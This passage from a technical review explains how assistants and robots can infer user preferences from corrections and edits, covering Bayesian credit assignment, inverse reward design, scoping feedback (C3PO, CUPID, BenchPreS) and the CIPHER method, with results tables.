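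In the email example, suppose earlier edits have left little doubt about the weight on brevity, so P is 0.1 for brevity and 1 for the other two features, and N is 1. Brevity then gains 0.05, formality 0.10 and plain layout 0.05. Formality gets the most credit, although brevity changed three times as much, because the earlier edits had already provided good evidence about brevity.

In their motivating example, a person pushes a robot away from a laptop that stands near a table. A robot that stores only its best guess learns to avoid both, while one that tracks its uncertainty can learn to avoid the laptop with high confidence and the table with low confidence. In simulations with 48 arrangements of the scene, the filter learned faster than the plain update, even though the simulated person corrected only the worst point of each path, which violated the filter's assumption about noise.

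The filter's confidence can still increase for the wrong reason. Losey and O'Malley note that the learner can calculate its new uncertainty before the person makes the correction, so the calculation can't reflect whether the changes were intended. If a user's edits always shorten the text as a side effect, the filter's confidence that brevity matters will increase.

### Corrections that depend on each other

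The methods described so far treat each correction as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can mislead. In its example, two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. On its own, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind what happens to the bag.

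Their method scores the whole sequence. For K corrections, the score under a given set of weights is

D = Σₜ δᴷ⁻ᵗ·r(x, yₜ) − κ·Σₜ ‖aₜ‖²

where yₜ is the planned path after correction t, aₜ is the force of that correction, δ reduces the influence of earlier paths, and κ sets the cost of effort. The learner compares D with the highest score that anyone with those weights could have achieved in K corrections. If the person could have done much better, those weights are improbable. Somebody who didn't care about the bag would have had little reason to make the second push, so that push counts as evidence that they did care.

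Finding the best sequence is slow because it means choosing both when to push and how hard. The researchers do this in advance for each candidate set of weights, so only a quick calculation is left while the person is correcting the robot.

Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates.

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
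| The whole sequence | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |

Treating the corrections separately was no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. More data didn't help either. The right weights sometimes looked most probable at first, then lost that lead as more corrections arrived. In a separate online task with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two.

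A text assistant usually sees only the draft and the finished edit, which corresponds to the final path. This prevents some misreadings. If a user deletes a bulleted list and then rewrites its contents as a sentence, the finished edit shows a change of format, whereas the deletion alone would suggest that the user wanted to drop the information. The finished edit is less reliable when the user couldn't fix everything, for example because they were in a hurry and fixed only the opening of an email.

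An edit can also be a response to earlier drafts. If the assistant overreacts to one edit and writes a very short email, the user may lengthen it only to correct the overreaction. A learner that considers this edit in isolation may conclude that the user likes long emails.

### Comparing part by part

A single correction can also supply many comparisons. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the earlier experiment with the robot that placed shapes in holes. One method compared the whole corrected path with the robot's planned path. Another compared the two paths at 30 matching points and treated the corrected path as better at each one.

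The test measured how well the learner could infer where the shape should go. When a neural network scored the robot's behaviour, the point-by-point method had an average KL divergence of 0.07 (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.70 for whole paths. With a weighted sum of features, the errors were 1.57 and 1.70, so the point-by-point method helped little. Its benefit seems to depend on a model that can use local detail.

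The same idea could help with text. Suppose all of the 0.6 change in brevity comes from one deleted paragraph, while the five remaining paragraphs become more formal. Brevity changed most over the whole email, but formality increased in five places and brevity in only one. This is a reason to doubt that brevity explains everything, though it doesn't prove that the user wanted formality instead, since they may have wanted both.

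Wang also built comparisons from the moments before a person stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse. These comparisons gave better predictions of when someone would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in one set of tests, against 1.18 for the point-by-point method. The models that learned only from preferences mostly worked as well for people whose corrections they had never seen as for people whose corrections they had, so an assistant might learn some common dislikes from many users. But everyone in the experiment had the same task, and combining email edits from many people would blur the differences that an assistant needs to learn.

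### What more edits cannot separate

Combining edits can't separate features that always change together, and neither can the more elaborate methods. In Ngui and colleagues' experiment with the laptop and the cup, more corrections to the robot's motion didn't help any model single out the laptop.

Moving the laptop while leaving the robot's path alone did help. The equivalent for text would be to keep the email fixed and change the recipient. If the user would happily send the original chatty draft to a colleague, the edit is less likely to reflect a general preference for short emails.

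Combining edits also assumes that the user wants the same thing each time. Suppose a user makes ten emails to clients more formal by 0.2 each and ten emails to friends less formal by the same amount. The changes add up to zero, so the learner infers that the user doesn't care about formality, even though the user changed it in all twenty emails.

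## Deciding where a lesson applies

The user who made client emails more formal and friends' emails less formal looks indifferent to formality only because the learner has a single weight for it. With two features, "formal to a client" and "formal to a friend", and a step size of 0.5, the learner would get weights of +1.0 and −1.0 from the same twenty edits.

Then the user writes to a landlord. Neither weight covers landlords, so the learner has to decide whether a landlord is more like a client or a friend, or leave the question open. The assistant learns every lesson in particular contexts and will eventually need to apply it in others.

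### Treating a written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem for objectives that engineers write for robots. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes an objective with lawns and dirt paths in mind, and it works on that terrain. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her objective has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

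"Inverse Reward Design" calls Alice's objective a proxy reward. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy, the training environment and a set of possible true rewards. The main assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to behaviour that scores well on the true reward in the training environment.

Write w for the true weights, w̃ for the weights in the proxy and M̃ for the training environment. A robot that follows w̃ in M̃ behaves in a way that has average features φ̃(w̃). The probability that Alice writes this proxy is then

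P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β·w·φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w)

This is the noisily rational model again. The options are the objectives Alice could have written, and β measures how good she is at choosing among them. Z(w) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities of all those objectives add up to one:

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β·w·φ̃(v)) dv, over every possible proxy v

Bayesian updating then gives the posterior, which is the robot's belief about w once it has seen the proxy.

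The robot can't ignore Z, because Z differs from one candidate w to the next. Suppose every route on the training map crosses one bridge, and β is 1. A candidate that values bridges at 3 multiplies the top of the fraction by e³, or about 20, whatever Alice wrote. Without Z, the robot would conclude that she is probably very fond of bridges. Z grows by the same factor, so the bridge's effect cancels out.

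Computing Z exactly is usually impossible, since the robot would have to plan a route for every objective Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, plans a route for each and adds up the results. The other integrates over routes instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β, over every possible route ξ

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's objective, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice, and infers her reward from them.

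### Why the robot stays unsure about lava

The training map has no lava, so the lava feature is zero in φ̃ for every proxy. The weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero, and the likelihood is the same whether Alice hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, the robot is as unsure about lava as it was before Alice wrote anything. It does learn about grass, because different weights on grass lead to different routes.

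A robot that maximises its average reward makes no use of this uncertainty. Averaging over the posterior gives the same plan as using the mean weights, and if the mean weight on lava is zero, the robot still drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample sets of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over the sampled w of w·φ(ξ)]

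Some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, so any route across it has a very bad worst case. In their tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking one for the whole route. They suspect this is because each step only needs a sample that heavily penalises one kind of terrain, whereas the whole route needs a single sample that heavily penalises every kind at once.

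"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but 5% of each test map was lava. The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava much better than one that took the proxy reward literally.

In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot could not tell from the training maps which sensor Alice's objective should rely on, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed. The client emails pose the same problem because they always became shorter and more formal together. A similarly cautious assistant would write emails that are both short and formal.

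In the hardest version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings per square. The proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 samples of target, dirt and grass. Many sets of weights fitted those three terrains but gave different scores to readings as unusual as lava's, so the cautious robot still avoided it. All the methods did worse when the system first classified every square as target, dirt or grass, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. An assistant that sorts every recipient into "client" or "friend" before looking up its lessons would make the same kind of mistake with the landlord.

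No person wrote any of these objectives, and in the simpler versions the researchers drew the proxy at random. The experiments therefore support the inference and the planning, but they don't test whether real designers choose proxies the way the model assumes.

### From lava to letters

An assistant that has learned "keep it short" from edits to notes has something like a proxy reward. The rule worked for the notes, and the assistant can treat it as evidence about what the user wants in that context instead of as an instruction that always applies. This extends the paper, which covers objectives written for robots, and the numbers below are invented.

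Suppose all the notes went to colleagues, and brevity has separate weights for colleagues and clients. The rule could have been "keep it short", which gives notes that score 0.8 on brevity, or "give full detail", which gives notes that score 0.2. With β at 5, as in the first client email example, the choice of "keep it short" favours a weight of 1 for colleagues over a weight of −1 by about twenty to one. The calculation doesn't involve the weight for clients, so if the assistant began by giving client weights of 1, 0 and −1 a probability of one third each, those probabilities stay the same.

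Now the user asks for a letter to a client. The table shows how much better or worse each possible letter would be than the one the assistant would have written without the rule.

| Letter | Client weight 1 | Client weight 0 | Client weight −1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (0.8) | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ordinary (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long (0.2) | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The cautious assistant writes its ordinary letter. With starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean weight would be 0.4, and an assistant that maximised average reward would write the short letter.

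The assistant needs the comparison with an ordinary letter. Without it, the short letter's worst case is −0.8 and the long letter's is −0.2, so the assistant writes the long one. If it measured length instead of brevity, the scores would swap and it would write the short one, although nothing about the user had changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points for the robot, including its starting position. The average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best, but the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

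The edits have the same gap as the rule. An edit to a colleague's note changes no client feature, so a Bayesian learner with separate features would stay unsure about clients even without inverse reward design. Inverse reward design becomes useful when the assistant has reduced its edits to a rule and discarded the edits. To interpret the rule later, the assistant also needs a record of the contexts the rule came from.

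Assuming complete ignorance about clients is also a choice of prior. People who like short notes may well like short letters. Suppose the weights for colleagues and clients are jointly normal, each with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. If the assistant is sure that the weight for colleagues is 1, its best guess for clients is 0.5, with a variance of 0.75. With a correlation of 0.9, the guess is 0.9 and the variance is only 0.19. Other users' edits could be used to estimate this correlation.

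### What the method needs to know

Inverse reward design requires knowing which situations a rule came from. This can be hard to establish when a user states the rule outright, because the user may have been thinking of clients too. It is easier with edits, since the system can record the request and recipient each time.

The record of edits doesn't show which part of the context matters. If all the notes to colleagues were about scheduling, the lesson could apply to notes to colleagues or to notes about scheduling. This is the credit problem applied to contexts instead of features. More scheduling notes to colleagues won't solve it, but seeing how the user edits a project report to a colleague or a scheduling note to a client might.

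Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, because it is unsure about both. An email assistant this cautious would hardly ever use what it had learned, because almost every email is new in some respect. Just ten kinds of recipient, ten kinds of task and ten topics make a thousand combinations. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem, and later work on Active Inverse Reward Design took up that idea.

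The method also has technical limits. It has to solve a planning problem for each objective it considers, it assumes that rewards are linear, and it can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

Applying a correction beyond the cases it came from can improve a system's answers or make them much worse. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions about clinical trials and turned simulated expert corrections to 299 questions into reusable rules. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. But for 17 questions about one class of drugs, the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group of questions, and its F1 score, which combines precision and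 completeness, fell from 100% to 5.9%.

### One objective for each situation

A single objective for many situations is hard to write, because a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate objective for each environment and had the system combine them. Each objective is evidence about the same true reward, so the likelihoods multiply:

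P(w | all proxies and environments) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) · …

An objective written for a room without a vase does not determine how much weight to give vases, but an objective for a room with one can then narrow the range of possible weights. The formula assumes that people write each objective with only its own environment in mind.

In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the weights for five grid worlds, once separately for each world and once for all five together. In another, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that moved around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, writing separate objectives took 51.4% less time on average, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Combining the separate objectives also produced an objective with 69.8% less regret in new environments.

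Some of this gain might have come from treating objectives as evidence rather than from dividing up the task. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied inverse reward design to the single objective. This reduced its regret in the grid worlds, but the separate objectives still did better in both studies.

In further tests, separate objectives helped most when a grid world had three or four of the five kinds of terrain. They helped less with only two, because the task was easy either way, and with all five, because people still had to weigh everything at once. The researchers also showed participants the route the robot should take, so nobody had to work out what they wanted, which may be the hardest part in practice.

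Editing one email at a time divides the work in a similar way. A user who fixes an email to a client doesn't have to consider whether the same change would suit a friend. A system could treat each edit as an objective for its own context and multiply the likelihoods, though this too goes beyond the paper. The features would still have to distinguish clients from friends, because the method assumes one true reward. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the mean weights, so their version wouldn't be cautious when writing to the landlord.

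### Feedback that spreads too far

Language models know a lot about clients, friends and landlords, but that knowledge may not be enough for them to judge the scope of a lesson on their own. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small model of that time, feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", and it tended to apply the feedback to other requests as well.

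Their method, C3PO, trains the scope into the model:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the feedback could apply and writes examples of each.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a near miss asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
3. The small model answers the requests to which the feedback applies, then revises its answers to follow it. Training teaches it to prefer the revised versions.
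4. For the near misses and for a set of unrelated requests, training holds the model to its original answers.

The loss function, which training tries to minimise, has a term for each goal:

L = L_prefer(requests in scope) + λ₁·L_keep(unrelated requests) + λ₂·L_keep(near misses)

The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback, half of them written by GPT-4. A 1 in the table's middle column would mean the model follows the feedback much better than before wherever it applies, and a 0 in the last column would mean nothing changes elsewhere.

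| Method | Follows feedback in scope | Changes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training only to prefer the revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Having the model reason first halved the spread of feedback to cases where it did not apply, but also made the model follow the feedback much less where it did apply. This drop was smaller with C3PO. Preference training without examples of where the feedback did not apply did worse than prompting on both measures.

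C3PO uses GPT-4 to identify where a lesson applies from a sentence of feedback, in which the user usually states the scope. An edit includes no such statement, so a similar system would have to guess. If a user shortened a note to a colleague and the system wrongly guessed that they wanted all work email shorter, it would write hundreds of examples based on that guess and train the model to apply the lesson too broadly.

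### Inferring the scope from past conversations

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tests whether models can work out from a user's history where a preference applies. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods when writing with Dr Park, who likes them. The model sees eight past conversations in which a simulated user gradually reveals such preferences through feedback. It then has to infer what the user wants from a new request that names the collaborator.

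Across the 756 histories, none of the ten models got more than 50% of its inferences right (precision) or found more than 65% of what the user wanted (recall). When the researchers supplied only the conversations that involved the same preference as the new request, scores rose by about 20 to 30 points. Most models also did very well when told the preference outright, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right precedent. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

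Most models did better on histories in which a preference changed over time than on those in which it stayed the same, apparently because they rely on the latest conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones in the histories with changes. If an assistant that learns from edits did the same, ten emails to friends could distort the next letter to a client.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well find precedents more reliably. The researchers also simulated the users and made sure each history contained enough evidence to infer the preference, which real edits often lack.

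### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Applying style preferences everywhere and subject-matter preferences only locally may work when an assistant is talking to its user, but it fails when the assistant writes to somebody else on the user's behalf, as with the joke in the loan application from BenchPreS. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), comes close to this rule when it describes tone and reasoning style as often stable across tasks and topical preferences as varying more with context.

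Forgetting does not explain those failures, because all ten models in that test could recall every preference. Yoon and colleagues also measured how often models applied the preferences that did belong:

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% |

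Mistral 7B had the lowest error rate in the last column mainly because it ignored preferences of both kinds. Reasoning before answering instead raised both rates in the two model families the researchers compared. With an added instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences, however, the reasoning version of one model did better than its plain version on both measures. Emojis and nicknames were particularly hard to suppress.

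Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, asked models whether a preference should decide the answer, contribute to it or play no part. For example, a fondness for music with a strong rhythm should play no part when the user asks for something to fall asleep to. People recognised 86% of the preferences that should play no part, while four models recognised between 6% and 38%. The evidence is mixed for the researchers' conclusion that more capable models do worse. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

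Choosing a suitable reply is also easier than writing one. Lu and colleagues gave the eight models in PairPref a multiple-choice version of their test, with the same four replies available in both situations. Seven of the models chose a suitable reply in both situations for 54% to 66% of the pairs. When they wrote their own replies, the models got both right in only 4% to 18% of the scored pairs. Claude Opus 5, for example, picked the reply that accepted coffee from the urn, but advised against the urn when it wrote its own. The two versions have different scoring rules, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model that can say where a preference applies won't necessarily act accordingly.

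The test also exposes a weakness in systems that filter memories by topic. A relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of the pairs. This was correct, since both situations were about coffee, but whether the preference applied depended on the user's remaining credit, which a match on topic can't detect. CIPHER retrieves lessons from similar contexts, so it could fail in the same way if it measured similarity by topic.

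### When users judge for themselves

Most of these tests use a language model to grade the answers, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked the users instead. Its 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had really asked, where only one answer in each pair drew on the profile.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the personalised answer | Preferred the other | About the same |
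|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

On average, people therefore liked personalised answers no more than unpersonalised ones, and pushing personalisation harder made it less popular. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's personalised answers by 48% to 37%, but rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 60% to 31%. The researchers had selected the pairs in which memory made the most difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use. People's judgments were also somewhat unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

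Automatic judges picked the personalised answer much more often than the users did. A developer who relied on such a judge could easily conclude that applying a lesson more widely had improved the assistant, even though its users would disagree.

### Keeping a lesson within bounds

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be selective, which helped a great deal in BenchPreS but less in PairPref. In PairPref, a stricter prompt reduced the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations from 71% to 54%, and raised the share of pairs it got fully right from 18% to 27%. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test with 1,700 cases, reports that existing fixes applied after the fact bring limited gains and often weaken the personalisation that users do want.

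Feng and colleagues' own remedy resembles inverse reward design. For each thing the user might intend, their system asks how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory)

Someone who wanted driving drums would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the request is evidence against applying that preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of inference to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In practice, a language model writes the request it would expect under each intent, and the system compares these with the user's actual request.

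On cases that a commercial assistant had handled badly, this method treated 83% of the individual preferences correctly, compared with 55% for a plain prompt and 24% for a prompt that only reminded the model to judge relevance. On the researchers' own benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 40% to 52%.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections to a coding assistant into rules and stores each one with its scope, conditions and exceptions. If the scope of a correction remains unclear, the system creates no active rule and the assistant falls back on its ordinary behaviour, which is a crude form of the cautious robot's policy.

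They first tested ways of presenting such rules on 19 coding tasks, using six models. The models followed 32% of the applicable preferences without any rules, 55% with all the rules in the prompt, 54% with only the relevant ones, and 70% when the system also used explicit criteria to check their work. Selecting the relevant rules made little difference because the test counted only preferences that applied. An assistant needs to avoid both neglecting preferences that apply, which this test measured, and applying preferences that don't, as in the loan officer's joke.

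With simulated users, the full system broke fewer rules on later tasks than any of the alternatives. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its violation rate was 39% on one benchmark, against 82% for the strongest alternative, and 13% against 16% on another. But these users explained their corrections in words, and a person who says "in this project" has mostly specified where the lesson applies. An edit to an email includes no such explanation. Under the same policy, many lessons from edits would stay inactive until the user had made similar changes in enough different contexts to show where they apply.

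## Inferring preferences in words with a language model

To store a lesson as a written rule, an assistant needs the lesson in words. When the user explains a correction, the explanation supplies most of them. When the user only edits, a language model can read the draft and the edited version and describe what the user seems to want. That description goes into the prompt for later drafts, where it takes the place of the weights w. Nobody has to list the features in advance, because the model can mention any trait it has words for.

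Gao and colleagues chose this approach partly because training a separate version of a large model for every user would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before the original model's release. Users can read and correct a description, and it leaves the model unchanged. The main alternative is to train the model on the edits themselves, as Misra and colleagues do.

However, a description such as "prefers concise emails" omits two things that the Bayesian learner kept, the probability that this preference caused the edit and the other reasons that explained the edit equally well.

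### How CIPHER works

For each new task, CIPHER goes through the following steps:

1. It converts the context, such as an article to summarise, into a vector (a list of numbers that roughly captures the text's content). It then finds the k earlier contexts with the most similar vectors. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
2. It retrieves the description stored with each of those contexts. If there are several, a language model merges them into one.
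3. The language model writes the draft, with the merged description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER computes the edit distance.
5. If the distance is above a threshold δ, the language model reads the draft and the edited version and infers a preference that explains the change.
6. CIPHER stores this description with the vector of the context.

In the first round there is nothing to retrieve, so the assistant writes without a description.

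If the edit distance is δ or less, CIPHER skips the inference and stores the description it just used. Gao and colleagues added this rule because a language model given two nearly identical texts tends to infer that the user has no preferences. The rule treats a small edit as approval, which is often reasonable. If the user changes only "Friday" to "Tuesday", the style was probably fine, and CIPHER doesn't attribute the edit to it.

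But some preferences never need large edits. A user who changes "5 pm" to "17:00" in every email may stay below the threshold each time, in which case CIPHER will never learn that they prefer the 24-hour clock. A hurried user who sends the draft unchanged also confirms whatever description produced it, including any part that was wrong.

CIPHER doesn't keep the edits either. It stores only the vector and the description, which saves space. If it described the edit to the client email as a wish for brevity, and a later edit suggested a wish for formality, it could not reinterpret the first one.

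### What the prompt asks for

In step 5, the model receives a prompt to state in a short phrase what the edit shows about "this user's generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". The prompt includes the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used".

Each part of this wording affects the answer. "Writing style and formatting" excludes the false shipping date, so factual correction is a missing cause. "Generic" means a preference without conditions. "Widely used" could mean used often by this user or by people in general, and the second meaning favours common preferences over unusual ones. A short phrase leaves little room for exceptions or a second possible reason.

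The prompt also gives the model only the two versions of the text, without the article or notes behind them, and doesn't identify the recipient. For the client email, a natural answer would be "concise and professional". That phrase doesn't mention clients, so only the stored vector limits the preference to them, and the vector may well match a message to a colleague about the same order.

Without an instruction to infer generic preferences, a model might describe the content of one document, for example by concluding that the user likes summaries to mention diamond thieves. The instruction helps prevent such narrow lessons, but it also encourages overly broad ones, and a single edit can't show which mistake is more likely.

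The prompt for merging descriptions pushes in the same direction, since it asks for the "most represented" preferences. It also describes them as preferences the assistant has used successfully. That is false for any description that was inferred from a large edit and hasn't been retrieved since, because the assistant has never used it to write anything.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

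Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and on emails written from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The user's hidden preference depended on the kind of source text, which the assistant was not told. The summaries used five kinds of source text. For example, the user wanted news articles turned into playful stories for young children, and encyclopedia articles into brief bullet points. The emails used four kinds, and the user's preferences included informal messages to friends with no closing and structured reports to superiors.

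The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all contexts, learned from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all contexts, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt, with no description | 38,560 | 32,405 |
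| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. For summaries, its best version used only about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as an assistant that learned nothing, whereas putting past edits in the prompt used more than five times as many.

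With summaries, using one preference for all contexts led to more editing than using no preference. The 65,218 figure is rough because the three runs differed a lot, but the 57,915 varied much less. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single description pushes the assistant further towards one style than it would go by default, so users make more edits whenever that style is wrong. For example, a user who wants a children's story has more to change in a list of bullet points than in a plain paragraph.

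People played only a small part in the evaluation. Seven evaluators compared pairs of summaries against a stated preference, and the majority chose CIPHER's summary over one written from past edits in 73% of the 15 pairs. Three others edited 20 summaries to fit stated preferences. Their edits totaled 211 on average for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for summaries written from the true preference. These people applied preferences the researchers gave them, so the results don't show that CIPHER can learn what a real user wants. Gröner and Chiou tested simplified methods of this kind on people editing for an assigned audience and concluded that inferring preferences brought no benefit.

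### Why the email edits shrank

The 73% reduction in edit distance, from about 156 tokens per email to 42, is hard to explain, because CIPHER was barely better than chance, if at all, at finding the right kind of past email. Depending on the version, its retrieved contexts were of the same kind as the current one in 25% to 27% of cases. There were four equally common kinds, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. For summaries, retrieval was right in 66% to 82% of cases.

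Part of the answer is that the email preferences were similar to each other and easy to satisfy. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that the test's preferences often overlap or describe what a language model does anyway, such as being "clear". They had GPT-4o rate, on a scale from −2 to 2, how well texts matched the true preferences. Telling the assistant the true preference raised the rating by 2.45 points for summaries but only 0.62 for emails. A vague description like "concise and friendly" could therefore work fairly well for emails, even if it came from the wrong kind of text.

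But using one preference for all contexts reduced the email edits by only 14% to 21%, and it should have worked about as well as CIPHER if any vague description were enough. The rule for small edits may account for much of the difference. Suppose retrieval is random, k is 1, and the memory holds two descriptions. "Short and polite" suits three of the four kinds of email, and "no closing" suits one. Whenever CIPHER draws "short and polite", there is a 75% chance that the user edits little and CIPHER stores another copy. The chance is 25% for "no closing". So the first description spreads three times as fast, and over 200 rounds the memory fills up with descriptions that suit most contexts. The two methods with a single preference don't select descriptions this way.

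This explanation is a conjecture. One could test it by running CIPHER with random retrieval, and again without the rule for small edits. If the explanation is right, CIPHER was finding wording that the simulated user tolerated almost everywhere, rather than learning which preference belonged to which kind of email.

Gao and colleagues also measured how often the description in use was closer to the right preference than to the preferences for other kinds of email. For CIPHER, this was 36% to 49% of the time. If retrieval carried no information about the kind of email, this figure should also have been about 25%. Either the retrieval errors were informative in some way, or one of the measurements is misleading. Either way, the version with the fewest edits had the lowest score, 36%.

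Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues later repeated the test and told the assistant which kind of email it was writing. CIPHER with k = 1 still cut the average edit distance from 48 to 12, although its descriptions were closest to the right preference only 3% of the time. Overlapping preferences make that measure unreliable, so the descriptions may have been better than the 3% figure suggests. Still, a large fall in editing is poor evidence that a system has credited the right cause.

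### Where the descriptions went wrong

Gao and colleagues examined CIPHER's failures on summaries by hand and sorted them by the step that went wrong.

| Step | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Inferring a preference from one edit (the most common) | The description captures only some of what the user wanted, or adds something the user never asked for |
| Merging descriptions | The result is more general than the descriptions that went into it |
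| Retrieving past contexts | An encyclopedia article about a film retrieves film reviews, because the topic matches |

The inferred preferences often left out traits that were obvious in the edited text. They frequently omitted that a summary now addressed the reader as "you", and for film reviews they sometimes described a question-and-answer style only as "consistent format". They hardly ever included subtler preferences, such as inviting personal reflection.

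The model also invented preferences. For news articles, it tended to infer "whimsical", a word that appears in none of the hidden preferences but is close to the playful language the user wanted there. But in the sampled descriptions, it also inferred a preference for "whimsical" summaries of paper abstracts in rounds 111 and 193. In round 199, it inferred "Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity" for a film review, when the user wanted direct and concise answers.

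Bullet points spread in the same way. The user wanted them only for encyclopedia articles, yet all three sampled descriptions for paper abstracts, from rounds 20, 111 and 193, mention them. Retrieving the wrong contexts could have caused this. It could also have happened if the drafts contained bullets and the user kept them, as another simulated user kept the questions about hot dogs.

Merging the retrieved descriptions can lose specific traits. When some contained "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the merged version often left out "second-person". A majority vote over phrases tends to keep what they share, which is usually the vaguer part. But the vote also gives some protection against retrieval errors, because one wrong description among five seldom changes the result.

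An edit by a real person led to a worse case of overinterpretation. In Gröner and Chiou's study, a participant had to adapt a summary about a Google note-taking tool to suit a children's television programme. They cut it from 82 words to 35, mostly by dropping details. From this one edit, GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences, including brevity, the active voice, the present tense, less formality, a factual tone and a "lack of imagery or figurative language".

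The instructions had asked for something exciting and fun to listen to, so the last two are close to the opposite of what the participant was supposed to want. The original summary had no imagery to remove, but the prompt had asked the model to consider features such as imagery and tense one by one, and to draw conclusions from those the user had made "or not made" changes to. In effect, this extends the rule that credits every change to things that didn't change. CIPHER's short phrase errs towards the other rule, because it has room only for whatever is most noticeable.

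### Rewriting until the text matches

CIPHER doesn't check a description before storing it. PROSE, a method from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, adds two checks. PROSE learns from texts that users write from scratch, but both checks could also work with edits.

The first is to test the description by writing with it. PROSE writes its own version of the text, and a language model compares this with the user's version and revises the description to reduce the difference. PROSE repeats this until the two texts match, the description stops changing, or it has done five rounds.

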